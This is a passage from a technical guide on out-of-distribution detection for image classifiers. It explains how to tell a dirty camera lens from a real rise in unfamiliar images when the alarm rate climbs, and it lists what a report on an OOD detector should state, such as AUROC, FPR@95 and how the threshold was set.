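The operator would see the share of all images flagged rise from 5.6% to 20.4%. But the same rise would occur with a clean lens if 28% of the incoming images were OOD, so the operator can't identify the cause from the alarm rate alone. Someone has to look at a random sample of the flagged images. If most of them show known classes, the operator can clean the lens or reset the threshold using recent ID images. Resetting the threshold automatically to keep the alarm rate constant would be a mistake, because it would also hide a real increase in new classes.

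### What a report must state

- The detection target, and whether the detector should flag or accept ImageNet-C images.
- The exact trained network, its accuracy, and any data it learned from before ImageNet-1K.
- The test images used, any that the experimenters removed, and how they resized the rest.
- The settings tried for each detector, and the images used to choose between them.
- AUROC and FPR@95 for every dataset, and for every type and severity of corruption, with MSP on the same network for comparison.
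- The number of training runs, with confidence intervals for the differences that support the conclusions.
- How the experimenters set the threshold, and how many right and wrong alarms to expect per 10,000 images at a realistic share of OOD images.
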